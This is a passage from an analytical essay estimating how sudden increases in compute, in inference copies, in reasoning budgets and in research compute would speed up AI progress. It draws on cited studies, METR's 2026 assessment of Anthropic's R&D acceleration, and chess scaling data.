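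Davidson gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The second model would have needed 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had tried the new methods at the old scale, it might have recorded a gain of only 2.5-fold. The difference between the two figures is the part of the gain that depended on more compute. Davidson asks companies to publish both figures, which would settle much of the disagreement.

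### From hardware factors to months of progress

The value of a sudden increase in compute can be expressed as the time that ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain:

months = 12 × ln(increase in compute) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Combined with a sixfold annual improvement in software, this makes effective compute grow 24-fold a year. At the end of 2025, taking over every running AI chip in the world would have increased OpenAI's compute at most about ninefold. That increase equals 12 × ln(9.2) / ln(24), or about eight months, of growth in effective compute. A training run on a million redirected chips would use about 31 times the compute of an ordinary 2026 Claude model, equivalent to thirteen months of growth.

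The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of software progress. The last column gives the increase in compute that is equivalent to a full year of software progress.

| Software growth per year | Ninefold compute | 31-fold compute | Increase worth one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 months | 30 months | 4-fold |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 17 months | 12-fold |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 13 months | 24-fold |
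| 9-fold | 7 months | 11 months | 36-fold |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 80-fold |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 8 months | 200-fold |

The faster software improves, the less time a given increase in hardware saves, because ordinary progress delivers the same gain sooner. The tenfold threshold for a capability jump is based on Forethought's figure for the growth of effective compute. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, a jump instead takes a 24-fold increase in hardware. The ninefold increase falls well short of that, and the 31-fold increase is enough only if software improves by less than about 7.8-fold a year.

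Measured from the largest 2026 models, the million-chip run is probably only a six- to tenfold increase in training compute, worth about seven to nine months of progress. Pretraining alone would take 90 days, so the reinforcement learning that follows would delay the finished model past the three-month limit.

Progress in 2026 seems to have been faster than any of these estimates assumed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses a trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. One of Ho's units equals about 24 index points, so the ninefold increase would add about 9 points and the 31-fold increase about 14. At 29 points a year, these gains amount to only about four and six months of progress.

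Under the old value of k, a rise of 29 points a year would mean that effective compute was growing over a thousandfold annually, which is hard to believe. More likely, reinforcement learning raises scores in ways that a larger pretraining run would not, so that value no longer describes the whole trend. AI may also be speeding up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI's labour has already made research about twice as fast. Either way, ordinary progress is faster than it was in 2024, so a gain from hardware alone would have to be larger to stand out.

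### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues ask how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if an AI can complete it 50% of the time, using software tasks. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In one model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and new algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Since compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

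The researchers tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes made with nearly the same software. Within each family, the time horizon rose with compute roughly in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening at the top. They consider this consistent with the model but not decisive evidence for it.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. These dates are probably too late, because they rest on data up to 2025 and progress has been faster since then. The model also assumes that neither human nor AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software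 Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, predicted that compute limits would slow the trend only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms.

A sudden increase in compute would immediately deliver only part of the gain that the proportional relationship implies. If all progress ultimately follows compute, a ninefold increase is worth 19 months of progress, as in the first row of the table. But much of that gain would come through experiments that lead to better algorithms, and those take months to run and apply. With software fixed, the developer gets only the direct effect of the extra compute. Ho and colleagues found that each of their units corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long, so the 0.39 units from ten times the compute would make the horizon about four times as long. A model that could manage tasks of one working day would then manage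 tasks of about four working days.

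## What more copies, faster copies and longer reasoning add

A developer can also use spare chips to run a model it has already trained. A million H100s could run about ten million copies of a large model at once. The copies are no smarter than the original, so how much they add depends on whether the work can be split among them and whether anyone can check the answers.

### Why a trained model is cheap to run

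Training takes about six operations per connection for each token of text, while generating a token takes two. The number of tokens makes a larger difference, since developers train a model on trillions of them and a long answer needs only thousands.

The compute that trained a model could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. In the worked example, 10,000 H100s trained a network on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days. In another 90 days, the same chips could generate 30 trillion tokens, or about 3.9 million a second. That is enough for 77,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each, or 19,000 if utilisation falls from 40% to 10%. The number of copies doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it rises with the amount of training text.

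A "copy" here is one stream of work, such as an agent working on one task. The worked example assigned eight chips to each copy, but a network loaded on eight chips can handle many streams at once.

The same method gives the number for a million H100s, assuming for illustration 10% utilisation and a network that uses 100 billion connections for each token.

- operations per token = 2 × 10^11
- operations per second = 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.1 = 10^20
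- tokens per second = 10^20 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8
- copies at 50 tokens a second = 10^7, or ten million

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, provides a rough check on the method above. It estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for running models and generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. The method above gives 240 million a second for that many chips. Epoch AI then converts tokens into human working days, using human thinking speed and the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for tasks of known length. The result is 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks the model can do.

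Memory can lower the count a great deal. Erdil (2025) explains in *Inference economics of language models* that each time a chip reads the network from memory, it can produce a token for many streams at once. An H100 needs about 300 streams before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With only one stream, most of its arithmetic circuits are idle.

With long contexts, the chip must also read more stored data for each new token. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, and each stream has its own store. Mistral Large 2, a network of 123 billion connections, stores about 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 GB per stream at 100,000 tokens of context.

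| A million H100s running a 100-billion-connection network | Tokens per second | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Short contexts, many streams per network | 500 million | 10 million |
| One stream per loaded network | 33 million | 660,000 |
| Contexts of 100,000 tokens | 92 million | 1.8 million |
| Contexts of a million tokens | 9 million | 180,000 |

The last three rows assume one byte per connection, Mistral's storage per token and memory running at full speed, so they are upper limits for that design. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token but does more arithmetic in exchange. Erdil finds that arithmetic often limits such designs at contexts of only ten thousand tokens. An agent that works for days on a large project needs a long context, so a few hundred thousand to two million copies is more realistic for that work than ten million.

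### The "extreme compute overhang"

In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (April 2024) based an argument about superintelligence on this surplus. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. If one H100 generates 2,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 40 a second, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. Erdil's model gives about the same speed per chip, so the arithmetic is sound for short contexts.

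devrandom assumes that the ratio will hold for the first AI as capable as a human. One such AI might replace one worker and pose little risk. But its developer could run a million of them on the day training ended, and together they might form a "collective superintelligence". They would all have the same weights, so any improvement to one could be copied to the rest. Others had made similar forecasts. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

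devrandom also gives a reason why the overhang might be smaller. A group of weaker models might reach human level together before any single model does, at a much higher hardware cost for each human-equivalent.

The main weakness of the argument is that the chips are already in use. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that people at several leading laboratories worried in spring 2026 that they had bought too little compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a very rough guess that laboratories use 60% of their compute for customers, 30% for training the next model and 10% for experiments. Any new copies would take compute from one of these uses.

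When a developer releases a better model, the number of copies hardly changes, because the chips that ran millions of copies of the old model switch to running the new one, though they run fewer copies if its network is larger. But the quality of every copy changes suddenly. As a comment on AI Impacts' blog puts it, one training run can take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the weights running many copies. This happens at every release, but capability jumps only if training has made the new model much better than the old one.

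A developer could still take copies away from customers and put them all on one project. That project might go from a thousand copies to a million in a day, a far larger increase in computing power than any available for training. The developer could have the copies reason for longer, make many attempts at the same problem or work as a team.

### Longer reasoning

Models usually do better on hard problems when they can write more tokens before answering, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the success rate on hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points.

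McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran models released from April 2025 to April 2026 on seven sets of tasks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. A model that filled its context window summarised its earlier work and continued, and it could submit many answers. The table shows five of the seven sets. Its last two columns compare one long attempt with ten shorter ones that share the same total budget.

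| Test | Usual budget and largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
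| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains in software were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems.

Hacking shows the largest gains. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' time horizon, here the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or four to eight months of progress at the past year's pace. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives that pace as one doubling every 67 to 91 days at the small budget and every 40 to 50 days at the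 large one. At AISI's earlier, slower estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the same gain would be worth 13 months.

Much of that gain may not be extra ability. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that paying a human to do a task twice as long also costs roughly twice as much. AISI finds a similar pattern for AI agents, which use millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. If a task seven times as long needs about seven times the tokens, only the remaining factor of three in the twentyfold budget is extra compute for going beyond what the model can do comfortably.

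Longer reasoning also stops helping after a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion connections on contest mathematics and found that accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens, then fell. Newer and larger models can benefit from far more tokens, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that the gains level off for models from every period studied. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 19 models, finds that they level off sooner on easy problems and that no amount of reasoning lets a model solve a problem too complex for it.

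Ruiloba Portilla also estimates how far longer reasoning can replace training. Cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference, although the token counts given for one science test, 1.6 million and 111,000, differ by a factor of 14. At those rates, matching a training run 24 times larger, which is worth about a year of progress, would take 40 to 85 times as many tokens per task. A developer with a million chips could generate that many for a limited number of tasks, if the model's performance did not plateau first.

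Using more compute on each task means fewer copies can run at once. If each task takes 20 times as many tokens, ten million copies complete only as many tasks as 500,000 would have before. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* applies this to the first AIs that match top human experts. If they cost ten times as much as a human expert, a company with $15 million of compute an hour could run the equivalent of only about 20,000 experts, instead of the many millions in older estimates. The essay predicts that costs will then fall quickly, perhaps within three months, mainly because of better software.

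### Many attempts at one problem

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. Millions of copies would therefore seem able to solve almost any problem.

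Real success rates fall below the formula's prediction because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives 88% success after 20 attempts. The true figure is 49%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the formula is an upper limit whenever attempts are correlated. Attempts by copies of one model are likely to be correlated, because the copies have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to misread a question in the same way.

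*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how the share of solved problems grows with the number of attempts, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explained why it grows slowly. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. The average over many problems shrinks much more slowly, often in proportion to k^(−α), because the problems still unsolved are mostly the hardest ones. If α is 0.3, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many attempts, and a thousandfold increase in copies cuts it only by a factor of eight.

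Using many answers also requires a way to pick out the right one. A test suite can do this for a program and a proof checker for a formal proof. Without such a check, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which fails when most copies make the same mistake. McFadyen and colleagues found that submitting repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised success by 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and by 9 points when it was not.

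The table above counts ten attempts as a success if any of them succeeds, which assumes a perfect check for picking out a correct one. Even with that assumption, splitting the budget helped much less in mathematics and software than on the exam, because each attempt at a mathematics or software task needs many tokens to make progress. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

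### Teams of agents

A team can take on work that no single copy could finish in time, provided the work divides. If a share s of it has to be done in order and n copies split the rest evenly, the time falls to

s + (1 − s)/n

of what one copy would need. With s at 10%, a million copies finish at most ten times sooner than one.

Communication reduces even that gain. If each of 1,000 agents writes a 200-token report and reads everyone else's, each reads about 200,000 tokens and the team reads about 200 million. Agents that manage others can pass on summaries instead, but these omit some information.

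A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* asked whether intelligence "stacks", so that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 would be as smart as GPT-7. The commenter thought not, and expected teams of AIs to resemble human organisations, which get more done than an individual but are not much smarter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a human example, the 1999 game in which chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four strong players had made suggestions.

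Other readers disagreed about whether having identical weights is an advantage. One argued that millions of copies could send their hardest cases to a central cluster, which would keep training the model and return an updated version within hours. Humans cannot share experience like that. Another replied that training on one task can make a model worse at others, and a third said that human groups probably benefit from their diversity. If the central cluster works, the copies get smarter because the model is trained on new data, not as a direct effect of having more copies.

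### Thinking faster

Someone proving a theorem may need each result before starting on the next. A copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten copies at the old speed may save no time. Models already think quickly by human standards. Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought is equivalent to about eight tokens a second, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second is about six times as fast.

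More chips of the same kind cannot raise this speed much. Dividing a network among more chips leaves each with less to read from memory, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the delays grow as chips are added. Beyond a certain number of chips, each token takes longer. Erdil calculates that Llama 3.1 405B reaches at most about 122 tokens a second on H100s, using 48 of them. It runs at about 61 when served at a sensible balance of speed and cost, so an owner with unlimited H100s could make each copy about twice as fast.

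Doubling memory bandwidth alone would cut the time per token by 20% or less, and that time grows roughly with the square root of the network's size. A big increase in speed therefore needs different hardware, such as chips built for fast inference, or better software. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute, but only after its algorithms become much more efficient.

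### Work that has to wait

Some work gains little from either more copies or faster ones, because much of it is waiting for processes they can't speed up, such as the growth of a cell culture. If a project consists of 30 days of thinking and 70 days of waiting for results, instant thinking would shorten it from 100 days to 70. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, much less.

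People and institutions cause delays too. American regulators met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings. More copies could have prepared the documents sooner, but could not have shortened the notice period.

Better planning might reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and extra copies could design several experiments to run at once if there were laboratories to run them in. AI research is unusual because most of its experiments run on the same chips as the copies that would plan them.

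## How far more compute speeds up AI research

Developers can also use spare chips for research, running more experiments and more AI systems that do the work of researchers. If that research finds better training methods, software efficiency rises and all their chips become more useful. In this case the extra hardware starts the process, but better software supplies most of the gain.

### Compute and labour as inputs

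AI research needs labour (people or AI systems that come up with ideas and write code) and compute to test the ideas. How much extra compute helps depends on how well it can make up for scarce labour. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI developers:

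research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- K is research compute and L is labour.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

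The table shows how much research effort rises when compute grows and labour stays the same, assuming γ = 0.45 and inputs that start in balance.

| σ | Relationship | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | perfect complements | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | complements | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 2.8-fold | 7.9-fold |
| 2 | substitutes | 3.9-fold | 26-fold |

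### Evidence from four developers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the ratio of compute to staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with the relative price of the two between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, in two ways and got opposite results. When it counted all research compute alike, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When it counted only how many experiments near the size of the leading models the compute could run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and labour perfect complements.

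The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. But the leading models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their money on experiments even as these get more expensive, they probably can't easily replace them with labor.

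The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. A fixed ratio is especially bad for the frontier-experiments estimate, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. The headcounts also include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

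### Ten times the compute for research

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a rough formula for the speed of software progress in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same labour, ten times the compute makes research about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for compute, which would make research 2 or 5 times as fast. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, each exponent should equal that input's share of research spending. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

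Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If the algorithmic part speeds up 2.8-fold and the rest stays the same, overall progress speeds up 2.2-fold (2/3 × 2.8 + 1/3). Three months would then produce roughly seven months of normal progress, less than the year that a capability jump requires. The next table adds extra labour from AI.

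| Labour | Compute | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress | Normal progress made in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 10-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.1-fold | 9 months |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 6.0-fold | 4.4-fold | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold | 7-fold | 21 months |

Labour here means working speed, so fourfold labour means everyone does four hours of work in each hour. Running ten times as many AI copies increases labour less than tenfold, because the copies duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. Giving each copy more chips can only about double its speed. A developer with ten times the chips would therefore probably be somewhere in the middle of the table.

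But a developer can hardly get ten times the research compute quickly, because research already uses much of its compute. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, so cutting off every customer would have doubled its research compute and sped up software progress by 37%. The hypothetical developer in Larsen and Dean's breakdown uses 64% of its compute for capability research, and would gain about 22% by moving the rest there. If Anthropic's research compute grew by a quarter, as its total compute did when it added Colossus 1, the gain would be about 10%. Increasing OpenAI's research compute tenfold at the end of 2025 would have taken more than half of the world's running AI chips.

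The speed-up would also fade, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Whitfill and Wu write this as

improvement per year = constant × quality^φ × effort^λ

where quality is how good the algorithms already are. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. A permanent increase in effort then speeds up progress for a while, and eventually leaves the software better than it would have been by a factor of (increase in effort)^r, where r = λ/(1−φ). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With those values, a lasting 2.8-fold increase in effort would eventually make software 3.5 to 7 times as efficient as it would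 otherwise have been. If software normally improves sixfold a year, that is a lead of 8 to 13 months, not counting any further help from the improved AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

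METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This was its central estimate, based on Anthropic's capability index. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

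Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The twofold estimate therefore has some public support, but the 80% figure is mainly a judgement by people who saw private data.

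If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates how much more by working backwards from METR's result. Because larger training runs also contribute to progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the figure to about tenfold because ideas have since become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

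Kwa (2026), also at METR, had reached a much lower figure in July by working forwards from the increase in code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. The estimate is probably too low for October because it uses older data and assumes no help outside coding, though some of the extra code may be padding, which would make the estimate too high.

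### How much of the acceleration came from research compute

More compute for experiments could explain part of the gap between Kwa's figure and Cotra's. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become several times more productive has a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion, because they have more ideas to test. Suppose AI multiplies labour by X and the company multiplies research compute by X as well. By Greenblatt's formula, progress speeds up by

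X^0.55 × X^0.45 = X

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this and compute for 45%. Applying that split to the 80% that METR credits to AI gives 44% for AI's labour and 36% for research compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because experiments are separate from the training runs that produce finished models.

Compute can explain the acceleration only if research compute started growing faster than before. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, but growth of that kind was already part of the old trend. Anthropic's compute bill nearly doubled each quarter in 2026, which fits the argument. However, its published allocation figures cover a single week in July, too short a period to show whether its research compute started growing faster.

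Tadepalli's split also assumes that Anthropic could buy more compute without driving up the price. The rise in GPU rents and the apparent premium for Colossus 1 make that doubtful. When compute gets more expensive, it makes sense to add less of it, which would leave AI with a larger share of the credit. AI's share also depends on the exponents. It is 56% of the total if labour's exponent is 0.7, and 24% if it is 0.3.

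Part of the disagreement is about how to divide credit for the speedup between AI and compute. If Anthropic bought extra research compute only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, METR can reasonably credit AI with the whole speedup. But a company that couldn't have obtained the extra compute would have sped up less.

If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got the gain from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, that gain explains the acceleration without any contribution from AI researchers or extra experiments. OpenAI's coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's own speed-up. METR thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025, which partly fits this explanation. It also thinks AI has since become the main factor, but its reasons are in the redacted evidence.

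### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by which AI can help to improve AI, through software, chip design and chip production. The delays below draw on 2026 lead times for chips and factories.

| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before the improvement helps AI research | Delay if AI did all the design work instantly |
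|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training methods, data and code | hours for better code, months for a new model | still months if a new model has to be trained |
| Chip design | speed and efficiency of each chip | about three years | about a year for large numbers of chips |
| Chip production | factories and their tools | three to five years | still several years |

A feedback loop with a long delay can produce enormous growth, but not a sudden jump. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) formalizes this with a number R, which measures how much an improvement in AI helps later research relative to how much harder the remaining research becomes. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and their effects die away if it is below 1.

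In Burtsev's simplest model, more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change R, so a small improvement can still grow at most R-fold in each cycle. If R is 1.5, that limits growth over a year to about fivefold with three-month cycles, 1.5-fold with one-year cycles, and 1.1-fold with four-year cycles.

Extra chips could shorten the software cycle. Ten times as many chips could in principle finish a 90-day training run in nine days, though communication between chips would take up some of the time saved. Engineers would still need time to prepare the data and test the finished model.

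### Whether a shortage of compute would stop a software explosion

Sceptics of a software-driven intelligence explosion argue that, with a fixed stock of chips, AI systems doing the research would run out of compute for experiments. In the CES formula with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.45, even unlimited labour raises research effort only 2.2-fold. Whitfill and Wu show that whenever σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ above 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. They find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then eventually have set off an explosion.

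The history of AI partly supports this objection. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in software may have come from algorithms that help only in large models. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research is still too weak to sustain an acceleration without growth in other inputs. Sustaining one would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The paper estimates that the gain per point has been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, but says it has been rising.

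The opposing view is that better researchers need less compute, because they can choose more promising ideas, design experiments more carefully and learn more from small models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and may get better at it. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

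Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right. METR's finding gives some support to the view that an explosion will happen, but Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing. A developer could test this directly by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover.

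A sudden supply of chips would ease the shortage of compute for experiments that sceptics rely on in their argument. Once AI can do all the research, chips can run both the experiments and the researchers, so ten times the chips would allow ten times as many of each. In the CES formula this raises research effort tenfold whatever the value of σ, though duplicated work would reduce the benefit. Extra hardware would therefore matter most to a developer whose AI researchers were already waiting for compute. But if useful experiments have to be close to the size of the leading models, the developer would lose the extra experiments once it used the chips to train models with ten times the compute, because each experiment would then need about ten times as much compute too.

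## Past cases in which computing power rose suddenly

The effects of hardware and software are easier to separate in games than in recent AI models, since anyone can run the same chess program on a faster or slower computer and compare how well it plays.

Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, which depend on results against other players. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

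1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 70 points gives an expected score of 60%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%.

### Deep Blue's chess chips

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 chips built only for chess. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip examined at least 2 million positions a second, and that a general-purpose computer would have needed to run up to 100 billion instructions a second to match one chip. The whole machine averaged 200 million positions a second, about 10,000 times as many as a good program on a home computer.

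Deep Blue's speed built up gradually, over eleven years and several generations of hardware. The first machine in the series, from 1986, examined about 50,000 positions a second, and speed rose 4,000-fold from there. Doubling every two years would have produced about a 45-fold increase over the same period. The chip in the 1996 version of Deep Blue took three years to design, about as long as an AI accelerator takes today.

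Speed alone was not enough for Deep Blue to win its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov. The match was level after four games, but Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chip, put more chess knowledge into the chip and made it adjustable, so that the team could correct weaknesses between games. The team chose not to do software work that might have made the machine two to four times faster.

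Deep Blue scored 2 points out of 6 in its first match and 3.5 in its second, a difference equivalent to about 180 rating points. The second machine was roughly twice as fast, which would normally add well under half that many points. Six games are too few for a reliable comparison, but the result fits Hsu's view that knowledge mattered more than speed by then.

### What a doubling of speed is worth in chess

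*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, measured how computing speed affects playing strength in Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. The program has a published rating of 3302 when it examines about 17.5 million positions per move. It played a copy of itself that had half as much time, which has much the same effect as halving the computer's speed. That copy then played one with a quarter of the original time, and so on for twelve halvings. Each step took 100 to 1,000 games.

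| Positions examined per move | Rise in rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1903 to 2716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2716 to 3030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3030 to 3240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3240 to 3302 | 21 |

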